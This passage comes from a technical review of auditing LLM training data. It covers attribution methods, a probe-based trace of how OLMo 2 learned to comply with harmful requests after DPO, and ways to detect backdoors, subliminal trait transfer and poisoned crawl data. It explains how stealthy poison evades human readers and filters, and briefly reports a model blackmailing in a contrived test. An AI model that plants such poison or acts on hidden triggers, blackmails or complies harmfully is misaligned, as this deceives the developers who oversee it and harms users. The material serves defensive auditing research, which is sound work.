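3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's answer together as the query.

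In the second step, a short phrase can rank ahead of a longer one if its tokens are rarer. If four tokens each make up 1% of all text, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻⁸. For two tokens that each occur once in a million, the product is 10⁻¹², so the program would keep the pair first.

A suffix array makes the first step fast. For each starting point in the answer, the program finds where the rest of the answer would fall in the array's sorted list. The longest match must be with one of the two entries next to that position. In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds to search all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, with answers of about 458 tokens.

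Matching a model's output to its training text works well when the wording itself is of interest. Liu and colleagues traced a line in a Tolkien-style story, "I'm going on an adventure", to Hobbit fan fiction. Moral judgments, however, rarely depend on a fixed phrase. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used OLMoTrace on 26,382 English answers that OLMo 2 32B gave to moral dilemmas. Only about 3.1% of the tokens overlapped with the retrieved training text. Of those matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning before it decided, 12% in its explanation, and about 1% in the decision.

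Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from many sources instead of copying moral verdicts. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the decision was often just a 0 or a 1, which leaves little to match, and OLMoTrace discards common phrases by design. Some matches were formatting or repeated parts of the dilemma. A better argument is that correct and incorrect decisions had almost the same amount of overlap with the training data, so copying doesn't seem to explain the model's successes. An auditor who traced a disturbing verdict this way would mostly find documents that share phrases with the model's reasoning.

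Exact matching can also miss copied code. If a model reproduces an insecure program but renames the variables, only short fragments may still match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses embeddings to find 100 similar programs, then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with the model's code.

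Neither kind of match proves that a document caused the answer, as both groups of researchers acknowledge. The same phrase might occur in 4,000 other documents, or the model might have produced it without training on that document.

### Estimating influence

Data attribution tries to estimate causes directly. The ideal method would be to retrain the model without each example in turn, which is far too expensive. Influence functions, which come from statistics, approximate the result without retraining. Let *φ* be a number that measures the behaviour, such as how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, and let *L*(*z*) be the model's loss on training example *z*. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

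influence(*z*) = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists how the loss on *z* changes as each parameter increases, and ∇*φ* does the same for the behaviour. *H* is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained model's parameters, which determines how far a given gradient will move each one.

Suppose a model has one parameter, with ∇*φ* = 2, *H* = 4 and ∇*L*(*z*) = −3. The influence of *z* is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. It is positive because raising the parameter both improves performance on *z* and strengthens the behaviour. If *z* is one of 1,000 examples, removing it should lower *φ* by about 1.5/1,000, or 0.0015.

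For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* has 49 quintillion entries, so programs use approximations such as EK-FAC. Even these are poorly suited to a whole pretraining corpus, where Liu and colleagues call influence functions intractable. Researchers can still look for patterns in groups of texts. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026) is an interactive heatmap of Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, divided into the 24 topics and 24 formats that Wettig and colleagues devised. Each of the 576 cells shows whether that kind of text tended to support or suppress a skill. An auditor could use the heatmap to choose which part of the corpus to sample, but not to identify which documents caused a behaviour.

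The wording of the answer under investigation can also lead influence functions to irrelevant training texts. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful opinions, then asked it about getting revenge. Its violent answer also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. When they traced this answer, influence functions pointed to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

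Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces ∇*φ* with the gradient of a concept inside the model. The concept is a direction, *v*, in the model's internal activity. Researchers can get this direction from an SAE or from a probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. When they used a direction for "evil", the same investigation pointed to texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

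Two other methods use less compute because they don't calculate gradients. Projection difference calculates *v* · (*a* − *a*′), where *a* is the internal activity for the training answer and *a*′ is the activity for the answer the untrained model would have given. An example scores highly if training on it would push the model further towards the concept. The vector filter calculates only *v* · *a*, so an example can score highly even if the model already behaved that way.

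| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The first two times do not include the time needed to prepare *H*. At these speeds, scoring the 1.7 million documents in OLMo's post-training data would take 27 hours with the vector filter and 23 days with Concept Influence.

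Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining, using four fine-tuning sets that were each half harmless and half harmful. A language model scored the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the score in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top-ranked examples raised it. For example, a full set of code, half of it insecure, produced a score of about 1, while the most influential part of it produced scores of around 10. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on a set of maths mistakes, probably because wrong sums look nothing like evil.

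The methods were also tested on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English conversations raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest raised it to only 0.8, and the model was just as good at following instructions. The improvement is real, but even the model trained on all the conversations wasn't very evil.

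### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

In a more realistic case, OLMo 2 7B learned an unwanted behaviour that nobody had planted. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Other instructions about length, tone or format had similar effects, and the behaviour was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

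In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced the habit to the training data. They collected 150 prompts on which the model had switched from refusing to complying. For each prompt, a program ran both answers through the model as it was before DPO, averaged the internal activity over each answer, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The average of these 150 differences is the behaviour vector.

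The program then did the same for each preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer's activity from the preferred answer's, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to the behaviour vector. For example, if the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, a behaviour vector of (3, 4) and a pair vector of (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Swapping the pair's labels would change its vector to (−4, −3) and its similarity to −0.96.

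In each of the five top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or explicit request that the rejected answer refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer was the refusal, but not all of these refusals were sensible. One declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. An auditor can use the ranking to find pairs that encouraged compliance, but still has to decide which requests the model should refuse.

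Goodfire then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs, repeated the DPO training, and tested the new models on 120 harmful requests from real chats:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Goodfire sees the second result as a sign that many of the pairs were mislabelled. Reading the pairs supports this, but the 78% alone doesn't. Swapping the labels also gives the model thirty thousand new examples in which refusal is the preferred response, and these would probably make it refuse more even if the original pairs had done no harm. Removing the pairs is a clearer test of what caused the behaviour, though swapping the labels may be a better way to fix it.

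The 84% result required discarding much more data. Twenty language models had written the answers. If they all contributed equally, removing four would discard more than a third of the pairs, compared with 8% in the first row. Each ranking method also picked a different set of four models, so it is unclear which models' answers caused the problem.

At 30,000 pairs, the probe reduced the habit more than either a gradient-based method or an LLM judge that rated each answer's toxicity, but both did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were removed. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which involved generating and scoring about 3.2 million answers to find the 150 prompts. Removing or swapping pairs also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, and swapping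 made it slightly worse at maths.

### Finding the habit without knowing what to look for

The probe needs examples of the behaviour, so somebody has to notice it first. Xiao and Aranguri noticed this behaviour in a public collection of a million chats, where many harmful requests had the same bracketed format. They then looked for a way to find such behaviours without relying on luck.

They randomly sampled prompts from the chats and pairs from the DPO data. For each prompt, they subtracted the activity for the old model's answer from the activity for the new model's answer, whatever had changed between the two. They compared every prompt with every training pair and displayed the similarities as a heatmap, with a row for each prompt and a column for each pair. A clustering program reordered the rows and columns to put similar ones together, so changes of the same kind appeared as blocks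 of colour.

The researchers read the texts behind the blocks and found that one group reflected formatting changes and another reflected longer greetings. Two more groups contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO but answered afterwards. The training pairs linked to one of these two groups encouraged compliance, but the pairs linked to the other encouraged refusal, so the model had learned the opposite of what those pairs were meant to teach.

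This map could show an auditor that the model had become more willing to answer harmful requests, even if the auditor hadn't suspected it. The map didn't isolate the role of the formatting instructions, because its groups mixed harmful requests that included them with harmful requests that didn't. Goodfire doesn't claim that the map alone would have revealed the connection to formatting instructions.

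### When removing the suspects makes no difference

The results so far suggest that an auditor can find the examples behind a behaviour and remove them. Rosser and Lee expected the same but mostly found otherwise in a 2026 study published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

They fine-tuned the mid-trained version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 example answers, about 1% of the set Ai2 had used. To save money, they trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. They picked seven behaviours that became more common after this training, including using bold text, presenting both sides of a question, leaning politically liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

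For each behaviour, they ranked all 25,000 examples using a probe, a language model judge, methods based on internal activity, and influence functions. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and asked it 100 questions. They compared the results with those from models retrained after removing the same number of random examples.

Removing the top-ranked 10% of the data generally worked no better than removing a random 10%, except for refusals. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like the phrase about valid feelings, yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model say it any less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

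The methods themselves were capable of finding bad data. Rosser and Lee showed this by mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, a mixture that causes emergent misalignment. They then removed half the data in different ways:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
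| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Internal activity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Influence functions found more of the bad examples than the method based on internal activity, but removing the examples they found helped less. Some bad examples evidently matter more than others, so the number a method finds is only a rough guide to its usefulness.

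The main experiment was small, and the fine-tuned model gave usable answers only about half the time, compared with 98% for Ai2's published model. The judge was also told to look for signs such as deference and hedging, which have little to do with some of the behaviours, including the use of bold text. But the judge's flaws can't be the reason that deleting the bold markers failed.

That result may not hold up. A reader who made a quick attempt to repeat the experiment, with help from Claude, commented that removing bold text from the right examples did make a difference. The model also used bold in 69% of its answers before any fine-tuning, compared with 29% in the original study, which the reader thought might be due to different questions.

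Another reader thought that whatever spreads such behaviours is scattered through the text in ways nobody can interpret. The reader compared the results with cases where a hidden preference survives after researchers remove every suspicious example. One of the study's authors disagreed about those cases, suggesting that if the hidden preference is for Catholicism, an expert on Catholicism might notice that every remaining document slightly favours it. If so, better-informed readers may be able to find the bias in some data that looks clean to today's reviewers. Neither the reader nor the author proposed a way to test these views.

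### A few responsible examples or many

These results conflict less than they seem to. Goodfire reduced compliance with harmful requests, and refusing such requests was the one behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reliably filter. Kowal and colleagues succeeded with narrow fine-tuning sets like the one with financial advice.

The number of examples that can teach a behaviour is probably part of the explanation. Suppose a model learns a behaviour after training on any 1,000 examples that encourage it. If the dataset has 1,200 such examples, removing 300 prevents the behaviour. If it has 15,000, an auditor could correctly identify and remove 2,500 and the model would still learn it.

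Rosser and Lee found some support for this by training on coding problems alone. The model still developed most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, but its refusals didn't increase. When the researchers added back the examples most associated with refusal, the model began refusing again, which is good evidence that those examples caused the refusals.

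They suspect that OLMo 3 had already learned to imitate several kinds of AI assistant during mid-training, and that almost any fine-tuning on helpful answers led the model to imitate one of them, including its opinions and formatting. If so, an auditor should look at data from before fine-tuning. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a model without mid-training.

Even a narrow behaviour can be hard to filter. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026; SFT is training on example answers) investigated why Gemini 3 Flash sometimes denied that the year was 2026. The researchers trained the model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, paired with either the original answers or answers from a stronger Gemini model. Only the answers from the stronger model passed on the confusion.

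They then focused on the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to these prompts and OLMo's answers to the rest was enough to cause the confusion. Replacing only these 734 Gemini answers with OLMo's removed it. But dropping the 734 prompts and training on Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect. The same thing happened with blackmail in a contrived test, where the important prompts were 540 that involved role-play.

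One explanation is that the other Gemini answers contained milder versions of the behaviour, which were enough to teach it when nothing contradicted them. The replacement answers gave the model a better example to follow. An auditor who can't remove a behaviour by deleting data should therefore try correcting the examples. Correction also worked better than deletion in Goodfire's test on OLMo 2.

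Tests with planted data rarely capture this difficulty. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid a small number of harmful examples in a large set of harmless ones and asked several methods to find them. With one model, 99.6% of their method's top 100 examples were planted, compared with 5.6% for influence functions. This result is impressive for data from a single bad source, but it is little evidence that the method could trace a habit that thousands of ordinary examples each encourage slightly.

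### Retraining to find out

An auditor can determine whether the top-ranked examples caused the behaviour by removing or correcting them, retraining the model, and comparing it with models retrained after the same change to random examples. Reading the examples can't determine this, however convincing they look.

Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of harmful requests, and this falls to 22% after the auditor retrains it without 5,000 suspicious examples. If removing 5,000 random examples instead gives 37%, 41% and 38% in three runs, the suspicious examples were probably responsible. If the random removals also give about 22%, the auditor has learned only that training on less data reduces the behaviour. The random examples should resemble the suspicious ones in length and source, because removing 5,000 long conversations takes away far more text than removing 5,000 short ones.

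The auditor also needs to retrain once with nothing removed, since chance affects every training run. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that a model retrained from a different random start answered only about 86% of the facts chosen because the first model knew them. An auditor who compared a retrained model only with the original would wrongly attribute the missing 14% to the removed data. Compared with a model retrained on all the data, removing every document annotated as a source for 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 percentage points, because the model had mostly learned those facts from documents that nobody had marked.

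Measuring the effect of single examples takes many training runs, because chance differences between runs have to be averaged out. *LoRIF* (2026) describes training 2,550 small models to measure the effect of leaving out each of 50 examples in turn. Testing groups of suspect examples is more practical, and the auditor can change the same group in different ways. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) selects 1,600 of 64,000 fine-tuning examples, deletes them in one run, and in others replaces their answers with refusals or with compliant answers. Keeping the selection fixed lets the auditor judge how best to change the examples separately from whether they were the right ones to select.

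Even for Rosser and Lee's small model, retraining took more time and money than ranking the data. A company or a well-funded research group can afford to repeat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, but almost nobody can repeat pretraining on trillions of tokens to check a suspicion. An auditor can run the test on a smaller model instead, but would then have to argue that the larger one learned the same thing from the same documents.

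## Looking for deliberately poisoned data

A backdoor may produce no behaviour for the auditor to trace until someone uses the trigger. In that case, the auditor has to search the data itself for poison, and the chance of finding it depends largely on how the poisoned text looks to a reader.

| What a reader would see | Example | What could bring it to a person's attention |
|---|---|---|
| An odd string or sentence | The same meaningless phrase in 250 unrelated pages | Counts of repeated phrases, then a search |
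| A wrong label | A threat marked as safe | A ranked list of suspicious labels |
| Fluent content that is false or faulty | A tutorial whose code does the opposite of what it promises | Running the code, checking the facts, or grouping texts by source |
| Nothing wrong | A list of numbers | Only methods that measure what a model would learn |

Counting phrases works best within one source. Many harmless phrases occur a few hundred times in three billion documents, so a phrase planted that often would not stand out there, but it might in a forum of 50,000 pages. Maps are less dependable for finding odd texts, since t-SNE can place outliers among ordinary texts.

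Tools that rank suspicious labels should catch scattered wrong labels, but they may miss wrong labels that always accompany the same phrase, just as they miss mistakes that annotators make consistently.

### What people notice

The largest test of how well people find poisoned data used images. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) recruited 48 professional annotators to inspect 16 kinds of attack. Each annotator checked 1,000 small pictures and their labels, knowing that some might be poisoned; 100 were. When the attacker had changed only the labels, annotators found 92% of the poisoned examples. In the five attacks that left the labels intact, they missed over 86%, compared with the 90% they would have missed by flagging one picture in ten at random.

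Tests of people reading poisoned text are few and small. The three described here all come from papers that present new attacks, so the researchers had a reason to want readers to fail. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), seven students looked for poison among 400 short film reviews. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three software engineers looked for it in Python code. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 students saw five texts at a time and had to pick the one with a trigger. Those texts were inputs to a finished model rather than training data, but the reader's task is much the same.

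| Material | Readers | Found, most visible kind | Found, least visible kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 48 annotators | 92% | Under 14% |
| Film reviews | 7 students | 78% | 24% |
| Python code | 3 engineers | 100% | 4% |
| Model inputs | 34 students | 97% | Under 20%, which is worse than guessing |

The row for film reviews leaves out one kind of poison that readers almost never found but hardly affected the model. In the reviews and the model inputs, the most visible kind was an out-of-place sentence. When code contained the least visible kind of poison, almost everything the engineers flagged was clean, and they spent about two hours on 375 examples, compared with 44 minutes for the most visible kind.

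All of these tests were easier than a real audit. The readers knew they were looking for poison, and it made up half of the film reviews, a tenth of the images and a twentieth of the code. The students who read reviews had also spent about two and a half hours on related tasks with the same kinds of poisoned text.

One engineer's method is worth copying. After noticing that a statement looked familiar, the engineer found that it had already appeared three times and used the code editor's search to find the rest. This method depends on seeing the same statement more than once. If a share *p* of the documents contains the statement, a reader needs about 4.7/*p* random documents for a 95% chance of seeing it at least twice, compared with 3/*p* for at least once. That is about 95 documents if 5% contain it, but 4,700 if 0.1% do, and by then the reader may have forgotten the first one. Two of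 the engineers said that rarer poison would be very hard to find.

People and software sometimes catch different poison. Readers found most of the poison in the film-review attack with the inserted sentence, but an automated defence called CUBE lowered that attack's success only from 96% to 95%. CUBE cut another attack's success from nearly 100% to 6%, although readers had missed over a third of its poison. These results are a good argument for using both people and software, but the least visible poisoned code got past the engineers and largely past an automated detector. Removing what the detector flagged lowered that attack's success only from 96% to 93% on one task and from 98% to 77% on another.

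*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) reports better results for a filter that measures how natural code looks. On a code repair task, it flagged every poisoned snippet from five attacks and just over 2% of the clean ones. Those rates would be excellent if poison were common, but if 250 snippets in a million were poisoned, the filter would also flag more than 20,000 clean ones, and only about 1% of the snippets sent to a reviewer would be poisoned.

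### Faulty content from anti-AI tools

Some website owners now deliberately serve bad pages to the crawlers that collect training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the output of three such tools. Two trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The third, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code that look normal but contain errors.

The researchers checked 322 of Poison Fountain's documents by hand and found false claims, misused or invented functions, or broken logic in 68% of them. The three checkers agreed closely, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels from six language models given the same instructions matched theirs much less closely, scoring between 0.16 and 0.57. People can evidently recognise these faults when they know what to look for, but the researchers didn't test whether someone expecting ordinary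 code would notice them.

Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the cleaning steps used for StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. About two thirds of the Poison Fountain code was defective both before and after filtering. The filter checks a program's form, not whether it works. The share of Poison Fountain's text that passed ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three cleaning pipelines, but none of them removed it for being wrong.

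Some of this material has reached public archives. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that served the output of such tools. Zhang and colleagues then scanned 443 million documents in FineWeb, an English pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl, and found one page from a maze. The page contained phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence.

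Anyone who read that page would see that it was nonsense, but someone reading documents at random would need to read 421 million of them for a 95% chance of reaching it. The researchers could find it much more easily because people on Reddit had disclosed the maze's address.

One page of nonsense is unlikely to do much harm. The faulty code is more worrying, but the 93.6% applies only if someone uploads the code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's data comes from. The researchers didn't train a model on any of the tools' output, so the effect of that output is unknown.

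### When there is nothing to see

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from another model's output that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
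2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

A reader would see only lists such as "412, 533, 654". The trait can pass through them because the teacher and student usually start as the same model. The instruction to love cats slightly changes which digits the teacher tends to choose, and training the student to choose digits the same way can also move it towards the teacher's other habits. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough training step on a teacher's output moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic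 Distillation* (2026) found that students copy their teachers' internal activity in fine detail instead of learning a broader meaning, which helps explain why reading the data doesn't help.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found the effect in some open models but not others, and only when they trained a small add-on to the model, known as a LoRA adapter, rather than all the model's parameters. The effect also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left it out.

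This makes accidental transfer less alarming, but it doesn't rule out deliberate misuse. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned instruction data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested. They recommend combining provenance records, audits of whole datasets and tests of the trained model.

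### Putting a hidden trait into words

An auditor may still be able to learn what such data would teach. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, present a method called SALVE that, unlike the earlier one for predicting a preference for pandas, doesn't depend on someone asking the right question. It looks for the instruction *s* that makes the existing answers most likely, by minimising the average of

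−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*),

where *x* is a prompt in the dataset, *y* is its answer, and *p* is the probability according to the model before fine-tuning. If a model wrote the answers while following a hidden instruction, that instruction should on average fit them better than any other.

Trying every possible instruction is impossible, so SALVE first uses training to find a list of numbers that works in place of an instruction, then has the model put it into words. It builds the wording one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the dataset. For a dataset of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats, SALVE produced a description of an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

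SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also prompts the model for a description did so in 7, and the other seven methods tested never did. SALVE also worked on a selection of real preference data that taught a hidden preference. It was less reliable when researchers had created the teacher's trait by changing the teacher's internal activity. It sometimes named a trait that the student didn't pick up in training, so a warning from SALVE doesn't prove that the data would change a model.

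A second approach compares several trained models. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, fine-tune copies of one model on different tasks, using data from the same teacher. Each task teaches different skills in different amounts, but the hidden trait should change every copy in much the same way. In its simplest form, the method takes the average change in each direction and divides it by the variance across datasets. With invented numbers for four datasets:

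| Direction of change | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trait | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Maths skill | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |

The average change mostly reflects maths, but the trait is far larger after the division. The auditor then exaggerates this direction in the model and reads what the model writes. In the experiments, models with an exaggerated trait began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait, so a person has to judge whether the change in the answers is a hidden preference or an ordinary skill. It also needs several varied datasets from one teacher, which an outside auditor may not have.

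### Knowing where each document came from

A provenance record lists where a document came from, who or what wrote it, when the developer collected it, and how the developer changed it. If an auditor learns that a site served faulty code from March onwards, they can use the record to pull out everything collected from it since then without having to recognise the faults. Searching for known copies of Poison Fountain's output wouldn't work, because it generates new content for each request. In FineWeb, for example, the maze page's timestamp matched a Common Crawl capture to the second, which confirmed where the page came from.

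For data written by a model, the record should name that model. Subliminal learning is most consistent when the model that wrote the data and the model trained on it come from the same original model. When they do, a developer could give the data extra checks or use a different model to write it.

Support for provenance records comes more from examples like these than from measured results. The records also can't show that a document is safe. A reputable site may publish a poisoned comment, and if the record gives only the site's name, an auditor can't use it to tell the comment from the article above it.

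### Comparing the data with trusted examples

Many automated defences compare suspicious data with a small set that the developer believes is clean. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when a small part of that set is poisoned. One detector found 99.95% of the poisoned data when it had 100 clean images for comparison, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A program for recognising poisoned models scored 99.9 out of 100 with 1,000 clean images, but 62.8 when ten of the 1,000 were poisoned, on a scale where guessing would score 50.

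Having people approve the trusted set is risky, since annotators missed most of the poisoned examples whose labels had not been changed. A better source is material whose origin the developer controls, such as replies written by its own staff. Zeng and colleagues also built a program that picks out clean examples automatically. It made no mistakes under a wide range of attacks, but they tested it only on images.

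### Using a few known poisons to find the rest

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use confirmed poison as well as confirmed clean examples. Their program turns each image into an embedding and compares it with the verified ones. The image's poison score is

Σ *gⱼ* exp(*τsⱼ*) / Σ exp(*τsⱼ*),

where both sums run over the verified images. Here *sⱼ* is the cosine similarity to verified image *j*, *gⱼ* is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and *τ* sets how much the closest images count. SAGE removes anything that scores at least 0.5.

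Suppose there are 20 clean images and two poisoned ones, and *τ* is 10. A new image has a similarity of 0.5 to every clean image and 0.8 to both poisoned ones. Its score is 2e⁸ / (2e⁸ + 20e⁵) = 0.67, so SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned images were 0.6, the score would be 0.21 and SAGE would keep the image.

The main tests on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, used that mix of 20 clean and two poisoned images. Han and colleagues also tested one attack on Tiny ImageNet, which has more images and many more classes. The table shows averages over 20 runs for attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image.

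| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images | 500 | 250 |
| Poisoned images found | 480–500 | 126 |
| Images removed in total | 769–995 | 187 |
| Share of removed images that were clean | 35–51% | 33% |
| Attack success without SAGE | 15–100% | 30% |
| Attack success with SAGE | 0–5% | 10% |

On CIFAR-10, removing nearly all of the poison is worth losing a few hundred clean images. SAGE was weaker against four backdoor attacks, reducing their success rates from about 90% to between 13% and 46%. It also removed 1,500–2,200 clean images instead of about 200 when the clean examples chosen for it didn't cover the classes evenly.

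The first two poisons are hard to find. In a set where 1% of images are poisoned, an annotator who recognises 14% of them would have to inspect about 3,400 images for a 95% chance of recognising two. If the annotator also flagged 9% of the clean images, as annotators did in Zeng and colleagues' study, they would raise about 300 false alarms. SAGE is more practical after an incident, when an investigator has already traced some of the poison.

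It may not work as well on text, because two poisoned documents on different subjects might have quite different embeddings. The engineer who noticed one suspicious statement and searched for the rest used the same idea, but searching works only when the poisoned examples share some wording.

### Testing the trained model

If the poison can't be found in the data, its effects may still be detectable in the model, and visual tools can help. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (2019) describes a tool that shows how inserted examples change a model's predictions and the distribution of its data. It was designed to explain attacks, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

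*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) reports a test in which fifteen people with some knowledge of machine learning judged whether image models were poisoned. They were split into three groups of five, two of which had an interactive tool. The groups identified 97%, 80% and 8% of the poisoned models. These differences are large even for such small groups, but the figures don't show how often people wrongly judged clean models to be poisoned.

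With language models, the hard part is guessing the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, for testing whether an audit can recover the trigger. One method tested a list of candidate phrases and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct possible triggers never found the real one. They produced strings that make models misbehave in general, which could easily lead an auditor to report the wrong phrase.

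An auditor with access to the training data can search it for candidate triggers, for example by listing phrases that are common in one source and rare elsewhere. "Tamsin build" might be on that list even if nobody reading the tutorials had found it suspicious. The auditor also has to test for the right behaviour, because asking the model about politics won't reveal a backdoor that leaks passwords.

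An audit should also be tried on clean models to check for false alarms. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) presents a method for finding poison tied to particular tasks. It reports no false alarms on six clean models fine-tuned on chat data, but notes that six are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

It may be possible to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that examines a fine-tuned model's parameters, using the trusted model it was fine-tuned from. The method often ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of at least 49,152. An auditor could then search the fine-tuning data for that token. Searching for "Tamsin" would probably turn up the poisoned tutorials within minutes, but searching for "build" would also turn up thousands of ordinary ones.

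## Handing the work to automated filters and checking them

A search for "Tamsin" is already a simple filter, because a program checks every document and a person reads only the matches. Most of a pretraining corpus needs this approach. A person reading one document a minute would need about 25,000 working years to read OLMo's 3.08 billion documents, and about 100 working years on average to find even one of 250 poisoned documents by reading at random. A developer who adds a new web crawl every month also needs decisions faster than any team could make them by reading.

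### Material that people should not or may not view

Some material harms the people who review it, and some is illegal to hold. The best-known case involved LAION-5B, a German nonprofit's index of some 5.8 billion images (Fortune, 2023) that developers used to train image generators. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched it for child sexual abuse material. Producing and distributing such material is illegal in most countries (Axios, *Child abuse images found in AI training data*, 2023), so nobody could simply browse the collection.

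Thiel's report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), describes a search that relied mainly on hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies, while a perceptual hash stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The search compared LAION's images with the hashes of known abuse images, then used classifiers and nearest-neighbour queries to suggest new candidates. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results.

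Outside bodies confirmed 1,008 images, according to 404 Media, and LAION took its datasets down. Someone viewing random images would have needed to see about 17 million for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Hash matching can't detect new material, so specialists still had to look at the candidates, but filtering greatly reduced both the number of people involved and the number of images they had to see.

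*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers share filters for this kind of material and for bioweapon protocols. Rival companies have little reason to refuse, since none of them benefits from training on either.

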